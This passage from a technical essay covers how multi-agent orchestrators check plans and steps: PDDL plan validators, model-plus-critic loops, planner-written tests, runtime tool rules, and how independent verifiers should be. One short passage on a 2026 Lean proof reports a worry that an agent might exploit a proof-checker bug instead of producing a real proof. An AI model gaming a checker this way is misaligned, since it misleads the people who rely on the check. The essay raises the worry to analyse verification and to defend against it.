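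$$R_1 \text{ holds at the start}, \qquad Q_i \Rightarrow R_{i+1} \text{ for every } i < n, \qquad Q_n \Rightarrow G.$$

Each step's guarantee must meet the next step's requirement, and the last step's guarantee must imply the goal. In a task graph, the guarantees of a task's prerequisites must together imply what that task requires.

The guarantees also have to remain true until a later step uses them. If a worker confirms a supplier's bank account at 10:00 and somebody changes the record at 10:05, a payment at 10:10 would rely on an outdated check. The payment tool can avoid this by confirming the account again just before it pays.

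If the checks are imperfect, the chance that a wrong result passes its check somewhere in the run is at most the sum of the chances at each step. For ten steps with a 0.5% chance each, that is at most 5%, even if the errors are related. This limit applies only if the guarantees imply the goal.

Checking each step may not be enough to verify the whole output. In the invoice job, suppose an official has authorised $500,000 in total, and the planner copies that limit into the instructions for all twenty batches. Each worker finds that its batch totals $30,000, well below the limit, and approves it. The system then pays $600,000, because no step was responsible for checking the combined total.

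The planner could instead give each batch a limit of $25,000, which would keep the total within its limit. But this would block an acceptable run with one batch at $40,000 and nineteen at $20,000. A single check on the total avoids both problems, but every payment must wait until all the batches are ready.

Some gaps are in the specification itself. Suppose a supplier bills one delivery twice under different invoice numbers, and the order is still open for further deliveries. Each invoice agrees with the order and the receiving report, and each is paid once. The run satisfies the specification given earlier for the invoice job, yet the company pays twice for the same goods. Checking more carefully against that specification would not catch the double payment. The specification also needs to require that the total quantity billed for a delivery never exceeds the quantity received.

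### Why checking can be easier than producing

Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, calls this asymmetry of verification. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Answering a BrowseComp question may require visiting about 100 websites, by Wei's estimate, but a proposed answer is easy to confirm. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a hypothesis proposed in an afternoon can take years to test.

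Much of the difference depends on whether the answer can come with evidence that settles the question. A worker can show that an open order matches an invoice by pointing to the order, but to show that no other invoice bills the same delivery, it has to search every invoice, and so does anyone who checks the work thoroughly. A single task can include both kinds of claim. Confirming that a BrowseComp answer fits the clues is quick, but confirming that no other answer fits could take as much searching as the original question. In the extreme case, no method can determine for every possible program whether it stops, even though anyone can write a program that does.

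Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes mathematics problems easy to mark, and a good set of tests makes code easier to check. Wei's five conditions for easy verification are an objective answer, a check that takes seconds, the ability to check many answers at once, results that closely track real quality, and a score that can rank answers as well as accept or reject them. Matching quantities on an invoice meets nearly all of these conditions, while judging whether a supplier's explanation for a freight charge is reasonable meets few.

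When a language model does the checking, how hard a mistake is to catch also depends on which model made it. Yefan Zhou, Shafiq Joty and colleagues found that weak models make obvious errors, while strong models produce elegant but wrong solutions. In some subjects, a larger verifier was only slightly better than a small one. A company that upgrades its worker models should therefore test its verifier again, because the false-pass rate measured on the old models' mistakes may be too low for the new ones. In the same study, a weak model with a verifier could match a strong model, which offers a cheaper alternative to upgrading.

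### A proof and an enzyme

Two results from late 2026 show how far apart tasks can be in this respect. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

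- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several independent proof checkers accepted the proof.

The checks reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) were quick. One checker took 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took about 28 minutes on 80. Sutherland also published hashes of the files so that anyone can confirm they are checking the same proof. Two older checkers returned "declined" because they didn't support one of the definitions. Orchestrators also need this third answer, besides accept and reject, for results that a verifier can't check.

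Rubinstein (2026) checked the full Lean proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis by computer and found no errors, and nobody had to understand the argument first. The separate explanatory draft that Rubinstein published in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* runs to 265 pages and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

Trusting such a proof mainly means trusting a small program called the *kernel*, which checks each step. Kernels can have bugs, and Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding them that year. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had not seen one do so unless somebody asked it to. Running several kernels helps because they are unlikely to have the same bug. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified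 Kernels*, describes a kernel, con-leche, that comes with its own proof of consistency. A second version in another programming language guards against compiler bugs.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about using Lean for mathematics, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero. It also reports that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. One of these papers claims to prove a conjecture from 1960, while its code proves a corollary. Someone who saw only that the code had passed could easily think it proved the conjecture.

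The enzyme search had no comparable check. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Claude agents a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters and told them only to find new systems built around a type of enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Over 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, the agents scored 3,564 candidate families and sent 19 reports to human reviewers. A second agent reviewed each task. One report described an enzyme gene next to a long series of DNA repeats, a layout similar to that of the gene-editing system CRISPR.

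Anyone with the DNA sequence can count the repeats. Anthropic's scientists found in the laboratory that the repeats produce distinct short RNAs. But when Anthropic announced the discovery, its scientists had not yet shown that the enzyme was active, and nobody knew what the system did. Finding out requires experiments, and reviewing more of the agents' text can't replace them. Reading the 19 reports also can't reveal real systems that the agents discarded earlier.

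Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude made the discovery with only high-level direction from scientists. A scientist at the University of Copenhagen soon challenged that account of how the work happened, saying in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that his team had shared its research with Claude and that the finding matched their work. An authentic log of all 949 sessions would show what the agents did during the search, but investigators would also need records of what went into the model's training and what its human directors already knew to settle the dispute.

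### Splitting tasks until each part can be checked

An orchestrator could try to turn tasks that are hard to check into tasks that are easy to check. In Tomašev and colleagues' version of this idea, *contract-first decomposition*, an agent may delegate a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the agent keeps splitting the task until each part suits an available method, such as an automated test or a formal proof. According to *DelegateEval*, planning then has to cover how to demonstrate completion as well as how to do the work.

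Several workers may make the same wrong judgement about whether "40 reams copier paper" and "8 cartons office paper" are the same quantity. The orchestrator can instead ask one worker to find the carton size in the supplier's catalogue and have a program multiply it by eight. This works well because a verifier can check the catalogue entry and repeat the multiplication.

For parts that a client can't check directly, Tomašev and colleagues suggest outside auditors, cryptographic proofs or a panel of agents. In one kind of panel, agents earn a reward if their verdict matches the majority's. This discourages careless answers, but it also rewards agents for a mistake that most of them share.

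The method works less well when the quality of the work depends on how the parts combine. Suppose the company asks for a report on whether to keep a supplier. The orchestrator can assign separate workers to count late deliveries, compare prices and list alternatives, and a verifier can trace every figure to a source. The report could still be bad, because one worker may have used this year's figures and another last year's, or all of them may have missed that only this supplier makes an essential part.

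The planner can fix some of these problems with checkable requirements, such as having every section cover the same dates. But a search for missing considerations has no clear end, and the final recommendation depends on how much reliability the company would give up for a lower price. Splitting the report into smaller sections would still leave that judgement to the step that combines them. In the VAT experiment described earlier, most of the failed runs under the finest division first went wrong at the combining step. A planner that must make everything checkable may also replace what the company wants with something easier to measure, such as a minimum number of statistics in each section.

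Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that people can disagree about subjective work even when they have precise criteria, and that some errors appear long after a task has closed. They propose a contract in which the agent doing the work deposits money in advance. The client has a fixed period to challenge the result, and a panel of experts or agents settles any dispute. This compensates a client who notices the problem in time, but it would do little to help the company if the report omitted the essential part and nobody noticed until production stopped.

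They propose this as a framework and have not tested it experimentally. For the supplier report, it would help most by reducing what a manager has to judge, since programs could check the figures and dates and leave only the omissions and the recommendation. The orchestrator should then send the manager only those questions. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests for approval start granting them without looking closely.

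## Checking a plan before it runs

A program can find some of a plan's mistakes before any worker starts, when fixing them takes only computing time. To check a plan exactly, the program needs a formal description of what each action requires and changes. Planning researchers usually write this description in the *Planning Domain Definition Language* (PDDL), which builds on the preconditions and effects of Fikes and Nilsson's robot planner. A PDDL description has two files. The domain file defines the types of objects, the facts that can be true of them and the available actions. The problem file lists the actual objects, the initial state and the goal.

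### Validating a plan by hand

Take one invoice, number 212, and a domain with four actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| fetch | The invoice has an open order | Its documents are loaded |
| match | Its documents are loaded | It is matched |
| search-duplicates | Its documents are loaded | It is unique |
| pay | It is matched, unique and not yet paid | It is paid |

In PDDL, the last action looks like this:

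```
(:action pay
  :parameters (?i - invoice)
  :precondition (and (matched ?i) (unique ?i) (not (paid ?i)))
  :effect (paid ?i))
```

At the start, the only fact about invoice 212 is that it has an open order. The goal is for the invoice to be paid. Suppose the planner returns the sequence fetch, search-duplicates, pay, match. A *plan validator* goes through the actions in order, comparing each one's preconditions with the current facts and then updating the facts.

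| Step | Action | Do the preconditions hold? | Facts afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fetch | Yes | open order, loaded |
| 2 | search-duplicates | Yes | open order, loaded, unique |
| 3 | pay | No, "matched" is missing | The validator stops |

The validator rejects the plan before reaching step 4 and reports the failed action and the missing fact. If the planner swaps the last two actions, every precondition holds and the invoice ends up paid, so the plan is valid. A plan without the payment would run to the end but still fail, because the goal would not be met.

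This takes one short check per action, even for a plan of a thousand steps. Finding a plan can take exponentially longer.

### How often models need the check

In 2024, a validator would have rejected most plans that models wrote. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reported that about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. Newer models do far better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new problems modelled on a 2023 planning competition and checked every answer with a validator called VAL. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planner solved 234, with half an hour on one processor core for each problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 when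 the researchers replaced every name in the problems with a random string.

The best model solved more problems than the conventional planner but failed on 115. Its plans still need a validator because a model that fails may return a wrong plan, whereas a conventional planner that fails returns none.

In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, Cheng and Ling (2026) asked models for complete solutions in one response, without tools. The newest models, Astra, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5, each solved the puzzle in all 960 attempts, although at most 27% of their solutions were the shortest possible. Four weaker models failed between 16% and 44% of the time. Of their 1,116 failed plans, 1,004 (90%) contained only legal moves but ended in the wrong position, so a checker that tested only whether each move was legal would have accepted them.

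Plans are harder to write when their parts interfere with one another. *Seeing Is Not Planning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on laying railway tracks so that several cars would reach an engine in the right order without colliding. The best of nine models, GPT-6.1 Sol, solved 30.5% of the hard set on the first attempt. Choosing among many tools is also difficult. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 77% of long tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 52%.

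Models are better at tracing a given plan than at writing one. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Terra a working layout, it correctly predicted all four requested future states in 91.3% of cases, but only 22.8% of its own first layouts worked. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a related gap in open models of up to 27 billion parameters. Larger size and longer reasoning made the models better at judging whether an action could run and whether a plan was valid, but did little to help them judge whether a goal was reachable. A model may therefore be a usable reviewer where no formal description exists, but a 91.3% success rate makes it far less reliable than a validator.

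### Joining a model to a checker

Kambhampati and colleagues concluded from the early results that models should propose plans and other software should check them. In their design, LLM-Modulo, a model writes a candidate plan and a set of critics tests it. If any critic rejects the plan, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt and the model tries again. This repeats until every critic accepts the plan or the system reaches a preset limit. If the critics never accept a wrong plan, every plan the system returns is correct, but it returns one only if the model proposes a correct plan within the limit.

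*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested the loop with up to ten rounds on models that are now old. For multi-city trips, separate critics checked the length of each stay, the flights, and whether the traveller was in the right city for each event. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 3.4% to 40%. When all ten rounds failed, the system could return nothing instead of a wrong itinerary.

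These critics were the benchmarks' own scoring code, which a company won't have for its own work. Gundawar and colleagues found that critics written by GPT-4 Turbo were equally good after small corrections. But a critic guarantees only what it tests. In another task, the aim was to meet as many friends as possible, but the critic checked only for clashes of time and place, so a plan to meet three friends would pass even if five were free.

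The critics' explanations may also help less than their verdicts. When Li and colleagues showed GPT-6.1 Terra images of how its layout had failed, 175 of 417 first revisions removed the fault, but 132 of those 175 failed somewhere else. Within a limit of 40,000 tokens, revising after feedback did no better than starting over each time. Both methods still need the simulator to identify a layout that works.

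Another option is to have the model write the PDDL and leave the search to a conventional planner. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe such a system in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*. Its orchestrator calls repair agents when the planner or validator reports a problem. On a logistics task with disguised names, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 7.3% to 100%. Gemini 3 Flash already averaged about 97% on that family of tasks and gained nothing.

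### A trained orchestrator for repairs

That system uses a large model as its orchestrator and has to call it at every repair step. In *Training the Orchestrator*, Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026) replaced this orchestrator with HALO, which combines three fixed rules with an 8-billion-parameter model.

A language model first drafts the PDDL from the request. The planner Fast Downward then searches for a plan, and VAL checks the result. Fixed rules settle about a third of the decisions about what to do next. They call an agent that writes a new draft if the domain file is empty, call the syntax agent if there is a syntax error, and end the loop if the plan is valid. For the rest, the small model reads the request, the PDDL, the current plan, the error messages and the recent repairs, then outputs a number from 0 to 20 to select one of 21 agents. Some of these agents are language models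 that each correct one kind of PDDL mistake. Five are ordinary code that repairs the plan itself, for instance by reordering actions or removing those that come after the goal is reached. The planner and validator run again after each repair.

To train the small model, the researchers recorded GPT-5-mini doing the same job and kept only runs that ended in a valid plan. They expanded about 200 such runs into thousands by rewording requests and renaming objects, then filtered these with another model. The final set had 12,000 to 15,000 decisions.

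| Orchestrator | PlanBench | Natural Plan | Classical puzzles | Orchestration cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 91.6% | 51.5% | 93.0% | $0.18–0.22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.8% | 91.7% | 93.0% (subset only) | $0.06–0.08 |
| HALO | 94.9% | 88.8% | 95.8% | $0.004 |

The savings are large, and success on four domains left out of training stayed within about 8 points of the usual rates. The 37-point gain over GPT-5-mini on Natural Plan, a set of scheduling tasks, is less certain because the comparison may mix two scoring methods. HALO's success rate counts plans that VAL accepts against PDDL the system itself generated. The rates for the two larger models on PlanBench and Natural Plan are identical to those reported by La Malfa and colleagues, who used GPT-5-mini to compare each plan with a reference answer.

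Repairs to the problem file can also introduce errors that VAL can't detect. One of HALO's agents infers facts missing from the initial state. If it added "invoice 212 is matched", VAL would accept the plan that pays the invoice before matching it.

### Checks without a formal model

Many useful checks need only the task graph and a few declarations about each task.

| Check | What the program does | Invoice plan it rejects |
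|---|---|---|
| Cycles | Removes every task with no remaining prerequisites, and repeats. Any tasks left over include a cycle. | Matching waits for the exceptions report, which waits for matching. |
| Missing inputs | Compares what each task reads with what its prerequisites produce. | A worker gets invoices and orders but no receiving reports. |
| Coverage | Compares the parent task's items with those in its subtasks. | The twenty batches contain one invoice twice and omit another. |
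| Permissions | Compares the tools a task needs with those its worker may use. | A worker with read-only access has to submit payments. |
| Budget | Adds up estimated costs, and adds up time along the longest chain. | Thirteen tool calls per invoice make 5,200, above the limit of 5,000. |

A company can add its own rules about order, such as requiring a match and a duplicate check somewhere upstream of every payment in the graph. This rule catches the faulty plan for invoice 212 without any PDDL. It also restores the link between the duplicate check and the payment, which SAP's planner could leave out.

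Coverage is easy to check for 400 numbered invoices, but a person or a model has to judge it for an open-ended job such as the supplier report.

### Simulating the orchestration

Structural checks can't determine which of two acceptable plans is better. *OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) compares plans in a simulator that follows fixed rules and calls no workers. The planner receives a task graph with 10 to 1,000 subtasks. It assigns each subtask to an agent, lists the results to pass between agents, and chooses how much of each result to keep.

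The simulator gives zero to any plan that omits a subtask, uses too many agents or declares an invalid transfer. It then works through the subtasks in dependency order. A subtask $v$ assigned to agent $a$ starts at

$$s_v = \max\left(c_a,\ \max_{u \in \text{Pred}(v)} f_u\right),$$

where $c_a$ is the time when the agent becomes free and $f_u$ is the time when prerequisite $u$ finishes. If an agent's material exceeds its context limit, the simulator compresses it and lowers its quality. If the plan forgets a transfer, that result counts at half its quality. A subtask's own quality is the geometric mean of its inputs' qualities, with a further reduction for compression. The final score averages quality, speed and token efficiency.

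With 10 subtasks, all nine models omitted fewer than one transfer per plan on average. With 100, the average ranged from 0.07 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 22.7 for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Mini. With 1,000, Gemini 3.1 Pro declared every transfer, while Claude Opus 4.8 declared 44% and omitted about 872. Using several agents raised quality by 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1 when each agent's context limit was 16,000 tokens, but by only 0.007 when it was 128,000. This agrees with Tran and Kiela's argument for using a single agent when everything fits in its context.

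Ren and colleagues also found that quality depended much more on complete transfers than on the number of agents. The simulator's rules partly guarantee this by halving the value of any result that the plan fails to pass on, so evidence from real runs matters more. Across six models, simulated scores correlated at 0.82 with the quality of real work in Claude Code, but the correlation ranges from 0.42 to 0.95 depending on which model is left out. Simulated time and token use did not predict the real values. In a more direct test on 20 tasks, the researchers used the simulator to choose one handoff to add to each workflow wherever that improved the simulated result. The average score for the real work rose from 3.75 to 4.15 out of 5.

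A harness could prevent most of these omissions, because the task graph already shows which results each subtask needs. When the researchers used code to add the missing transfers, Doubao's simulated quality on 100 subtasks rose from 0.44 to 0.66.

However, the averaging can hide serious gaps. If a plan omits one of a subtask's two inputs, the quality score falls by 29%, but omitting one of twenty lowers it by only 3.4%. In the invoice job, omitting one of twenty batches would leave twenty invoices out of the exceptions report, so a company should reject any plan with a missing transfer.

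### People who review plans

In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) observed 13 people at an industry research lab as they corrected plans drawn as graphs. Each person worked on eight questions, and the starting plans could contain errors. Participants could edit the graph by hand, ask a model to revise a selected part, or ask it to rewrite the whole plan. Ten of them inspected and corrected the plan before running it, while three ran it early and used the failures to decide what to edit. As they tired, participants went from checking intermediate results carefully to accepting outputs that looked plausible. The sessions lasted between 70 minutes and just under three hours, so an employee who approves plans all day may well become less careful.

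The researchers also broke plans in 1,150 known ways and gave a model the instruction that would undo each change. They ran the revised plans for arithmetic questions. The answer was right 84% of the time when the model rewrote the whole plan and 55% of the time when it rewrote only the selected part, or 66% if it could also see the rest of the plan. The difference was greatest when the model had to merge parallel steps (76% for the whole plan and 2% for the selected part) or add a missing step (86% and 13%).

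Rewriting the whole plan sometimes changed tasks unrelated to the request, a problem that targeted revision avoided. After a full rewrite, a reviewer should therefore see a list of everything that changed. After a targeted revision, the orchestrator should repeat its checks on the whole graph, because the new part may not fit the tasks around it.

### Mistakes in the model of the world

A validator checks a plan only against the domain description it is given. In the description for invoice 212, the match action always succeeds. The description cannot represent an invoice that bills for 50 units when 45 arrived, so the validator accepts a plan with no step for that case.

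Models make further mistakes when they translate a request into PDDL. Mangannavar and colleagues list several, including invented predicates, wrongly encoded constraints, mismatched types and missing initial facts. Some of these stop the planner or produce an error message that a repair agent can use, but a forgotten precondition does neither. If the model leaves "matched" out of the pay action, the planner has fewer conditions to meet and finds a plan sooner, and the validator approves it.

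People can look for such omissions when reviewing the domain file. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that people need to do this only while developing the description, after which software can use it for many plans. This suits the invoice job, where the same four actions apply to every invoice, and is less tiring for reviewers than approving each plan. The company can also keep a set of plans that should fail, such as one that pays before matching and one that pays twice. After every change to the domain file, it can confirm that the validator rejects them, although this tests only for mistakes that somebody thought of.

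Even an accurate description can go out of date. For instance, a buyer might cancel the order for invoice 212 after validation, so the payment step still needs its own check.

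## Checking each step while the work runs

A valid plan can still go wrong once it starts, for instance if a worker misreads a receiving report. If the orchestrator checks each step as it finishes, it can fix a mistake before later steps build on it. But nobody can write those checks by hand for a plan that was created moments earlier.

### Tests that the planner writes

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces VeriMAP, in which the planner writes acceptance tests for every subtask along with the task graph. The planner also gives every input and output a name that stays the same across the plan, so a test can refer to "quantity_received" no matter which worker produced it. Workers receive their own instructions and inputs but not the original request.

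Some tests are short Python programs. Others are plain-language instructions to a verifier, which is the same model as the worker and has the same tools. For the subtask that compares one invoice with its documents, the planner might write this Python test:

```
assert (outputs["decision"] == "hold"
        or inputs["quantity_billed"] == inputs["quantity_received"])
```

It might add this plain-language test: "If the decision is 'hold', open the documents and confirm that they contain the mismatch given as the reason." The Python test stops a worker from paying for 50 units when 45 arrived, but it would still pass if the worker held all 400 invoices, so the plain-language test is needed too.

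A subtask must pass every test. If it fails one, the worker tries again using the error message or the verifier's explanation. After three failed attempts, the planner receives a record of the failed step and the steps leading up to it, and writes a new plan that starts from the beginning. The system allows five such rounds before it reports failure.

### How well the tests worked

Xu and colleagues got these results with models that are now old, using GPT-4.1 as the planner and the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini as the worker. The generic verifier in the table is a model that compares each result with the subtask's instructions, without tests from the planner.

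| System | BigCodeBench-Hard (coding) | Olympiads (mathematics) | MultiHopRAG (questions about news articles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single GPT-4.1 agent | 36.49% | 40.8% | 68.4% |
| Plan without verification | 28.38% | 21.4% | 67.0% |
| Plan with generic verifier | 28.38% | 29.0% | 77.6% |
| VeriMAP | 40.54% | 41.2% | 78.2% |

VeriMAP beat the generic verifier by nine of the 74 coding tasks. It beat the single agent by only three coding tasks and two of the 500 mathematics problems, but that agent used the stronger model for everything. A single GPT-4o-mini agent solved 25% of the mathematics problems, so planning and tests brought the cheap model up to about the level of the expensive one. VeriMAP still generally cost slightly more per task than a single agent.

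The verifiers' errors explain much of the difference on coding. The generic verifier accepted all 53 wrong solutions, and replanning did not change its score. VeriMAP's tests accepted only 17 wrong solutions, and replanning raised its score from 31.08% to 40.54%, but the tests also rejected 16 correct solutions. Such rejections are a risk of requiring every test to pass. If fourteen tests each wrongly rejected 2% of correct work, and their errors were independent, together they would reject about 25% of it.

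On the mathematics problems, passing the tests was weak evidence that an answer was correct. VeriMAP accepted a wrong answer on 55.4% of all problems, compared with 65.4% for the generic verifier. Because the system retries until something passes, the remaining wrong answers are mostly ones its tests can't detect.

In one problem where the tests did help, the system had to find a value of $x$ that never solves

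$$(1+a)x^4 + x^3 - (3a+2)x^2 - 4a = 0,$$

whatever $a$ is. Under both systems, the worker rearranged the equation to isolate $a$, saw that the denominator was zero at $x = 2$ and $x = -2$, and gave both as answers. At $x = 2$ the equation reduces to $16 = 0$, which is never true. But at $x = -2$ it reduces to $0 = 0$, which is always true, so $-2$ is wrong. The generic verifier accepted both values. VeriMAP's plan had passed an earlier result to this step, and a Python test rejected $-2$. The worker corrected its answer on the next attempt.

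### Who should write the tests

With other planners, VeriMAP did worse than generic verification on MultiHopRAG, scoring 55.8% against 65.8% when OpenAI's o3 wrote the plans and 64.6% against 79.0% when Claude Sonnet 4 did. On the mathematics problems, VeriMAP did much better with o3 as the planner, scoring 68.4%, compared with 56.9% for the generic verifier and 58.6% for o3 working alone.

The kind of test probably matters here. For the coding tasks, the planner wrote mostly Python tests. For MultiHopRAG it wrote almost none, and relied on GPT-4o-mini to check answers against plain-language criteria. The planner had to write those criteria before any of the articles were read, so the verifier, unlike a generic one, depended on predictions of what a good answer would contain. If those predictions are wrong, the verifier may reject good answers and push the worker towards bad ones.

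A planner that is good at a task may still write poor tests for it. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best single agent on MultiHopRAG, at 84.4%, yet its plans with tests fell furthest behind the generic verifier. The experiment can't fully separate the effects of bad tests and bad plans, since the planner wrote both. For repeated work such as comparing invoices, a company can avoid the problem by having people write the tests once and the planner attach them to the right steps.

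Open-ended research may have no right answer to test against. In *Verified Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a model scores how completely each sub-question has been answered. A replanner then retries weak answers or adds new sub-questions, while keeping the earlier findings. The loop can stop once 80% of the sub-questions are complete, which is a much looser standard than VeriMAP's.

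On 25 market-research questions, the system scored 4.2 out of 5 for completeness and 4.1 for source quality. A single agent scored 3.1 and 2.6, and a fixed sequence of agents with no verification scored 3.5 and 3.2. The system used 850,000 tokens per question and took 900 seconds, compared with 100,000 tokens and 165 seconds for the single agent.

These scores need some caution. Claude Opus 4.5 was both the verifier inside the system and the first judge of the final answers, so the system could revise its work until it scored well with the model that would grade it. Human experts reviewed the grades and changed fewer than 15% of them, but they started from the model's scores. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test verification and replanning separately. On more than three quarters of the questions, the system stopped because it ran out of budget or rounds or was no longer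 improving, not because the verifier had judged the work complete.

### Rules that run outside the model

VeriMAP checks a worker's output after the worker has finished. That is too late for a payment, which needs a check before the tool runs. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. A rule for the invoice job might look like this:

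```
rule @unmatched_payment
trigger SubmitPayment
check !is_matched
enforce user_inspection
end
```

When an agent asks to submit a payment, the software pauses the request and runs a prewritten function to check whether the invoice has passed the match. If it hasn't, a person must decide whether to continue. A rule can also end the run, carry out a fixed action or prompt the model to reconsider. Ending the run would be a poor choice here because one bad invoice would block the rest. Other rules trigger when something in the environment changes or when the agent tries to finish. For example, a rule could prevent the agent from finishing while any invoice is in neither the ledger nor the exceptions report.

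Wang and colleagues tested such rules on a simulated household robot. The robot completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category, such as ones that would break objects, when it ran without the rules, and none when it ran with them. The rules also blocked some legitimate work, lowering the completion rate for safe tasks from 58.62% to 54.26%. Evaluating a rule's conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, in runs that lasted about 10 seconds for the robot and 25 seconds for a coding agent. If a rule requires input from a person or a model, the agent must also wait for the reply.

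The researchers wrote these rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of the hazards, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the rules would catch hazards nobody foresaw. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules instead, they caught 87.26% of risky code and prevented five of the eight traffic violations that the hand-written rules had prevented. Some of o1's rules were too narrow, for example protecting only the sensitive files named in its examples. Others were too broad, as when o1 was asked to prevent harm from spilled liquids and banned all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a plant.

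*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives every tool a condition that must hold before it runs and another that its result must meet. The software keeps a separate record of established facts and adds a result only if it meets the second condition. For the payment tool, the first condition could be that the invoice is matched, unique and unpaid, and the second that the bank returned a payment reference and the right amount.

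The researchers removed the checks in turn to see how much each one contributes. The table gives GPT-5.2's average success rate on three groups of tasks that use real tool servers.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Both checks | 57.0% |
| No check before the call | 52.5% |
| No check on the result | 46.2% |
| Neither check | 37.6% |

ToolGate rejected 29.4% of tool calls on this benchmark. It stopped 17.6% of all calls before they ran, often because the model had made up a value such as a file's identifier, and discarded the results of another 11.8%. More than half of the discarded results were empty replies from tools that had reported success, which an agent could easily mistake for progress. On a second benchmark, the checks reduced GPT-5.2's average number of tool calls per task from 6.78 to 4.21.

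A rejected result can still be correct. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about the weather in New York. The first tool returns 72 degrees and sunny, but ToolGate discards this because the condition also requires humidity, and then calls a second tool. The extra call does little harm for a weather report. But if a bank's reply to a payment lacked a field, the money would already have gone, and trying another payment tool could send it twice. For operations like this, the survey *Work Agents* (2026) recommends inspecting the current state before deciding whether to retry.

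### When the worker and the test share a mistake

All of these checks depend on someone having understood the task. If the planner takes the company's original request literally, neither the workers' instructions nor the tests will mention receiving reports, so every step will pass without them. More retries or a better worker would not help, because the instructions and the tests come from the same reading of the request.

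Tests are even less independent when their author has seen the work. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) found that when a model writes tests after faulty code, it often copies the fault into the tests, so the tests agree with the code. Such tests had a fault-detection rate of only 14%, significantly lower than the rate for tests written independently. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) similarly found that 3.84% of the tests models wrote from buggy code confirmed the bug and only 2.98% exposed it. VeriMAP avoids this problem because its planner writes the tests before any worker has produced anything.

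Reviewers can inherit a mistake in the same way. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) recalls a pilot in which later reviewers in a chain could see the earlier conclusions and agreed with them. Song's main experiment gives little evidence that starting a fresh session is enough to prevent this.

In that experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. It did only slightly better when it reviewed them in a fresh session than in the original session, and the difference could be due to chance. A second review in the original session did significantly worse than one fresh review.

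Adding a different model helped more. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 of the 150 planted errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Reviewers from other companies also raised some false alarms of their own, most often by reporting that a real feature of a tool didn't exist. The experiment was small, and a program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, but nobody checked its accuracy by hand.

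### Choosing an independent verifier

A much larger comparison also favours different models. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems and measured what they call *verifier gain*:

$$\text{gain} = \text{correct share of accepted answers} - \text{correct share of all answers}.$$

The verifier described earlier, which accepted 95% of correct runs and 30% of wrong ones, has a gain of 12.7 percentage points when 80% of runs are correct. Gains were largest when the verifier and worker came from different model families, smaller when they were different models from the same family, and smallest when a model checked its own work. Stronger models were also more likely to accept wrong answers that came from themselves or other models in their family.

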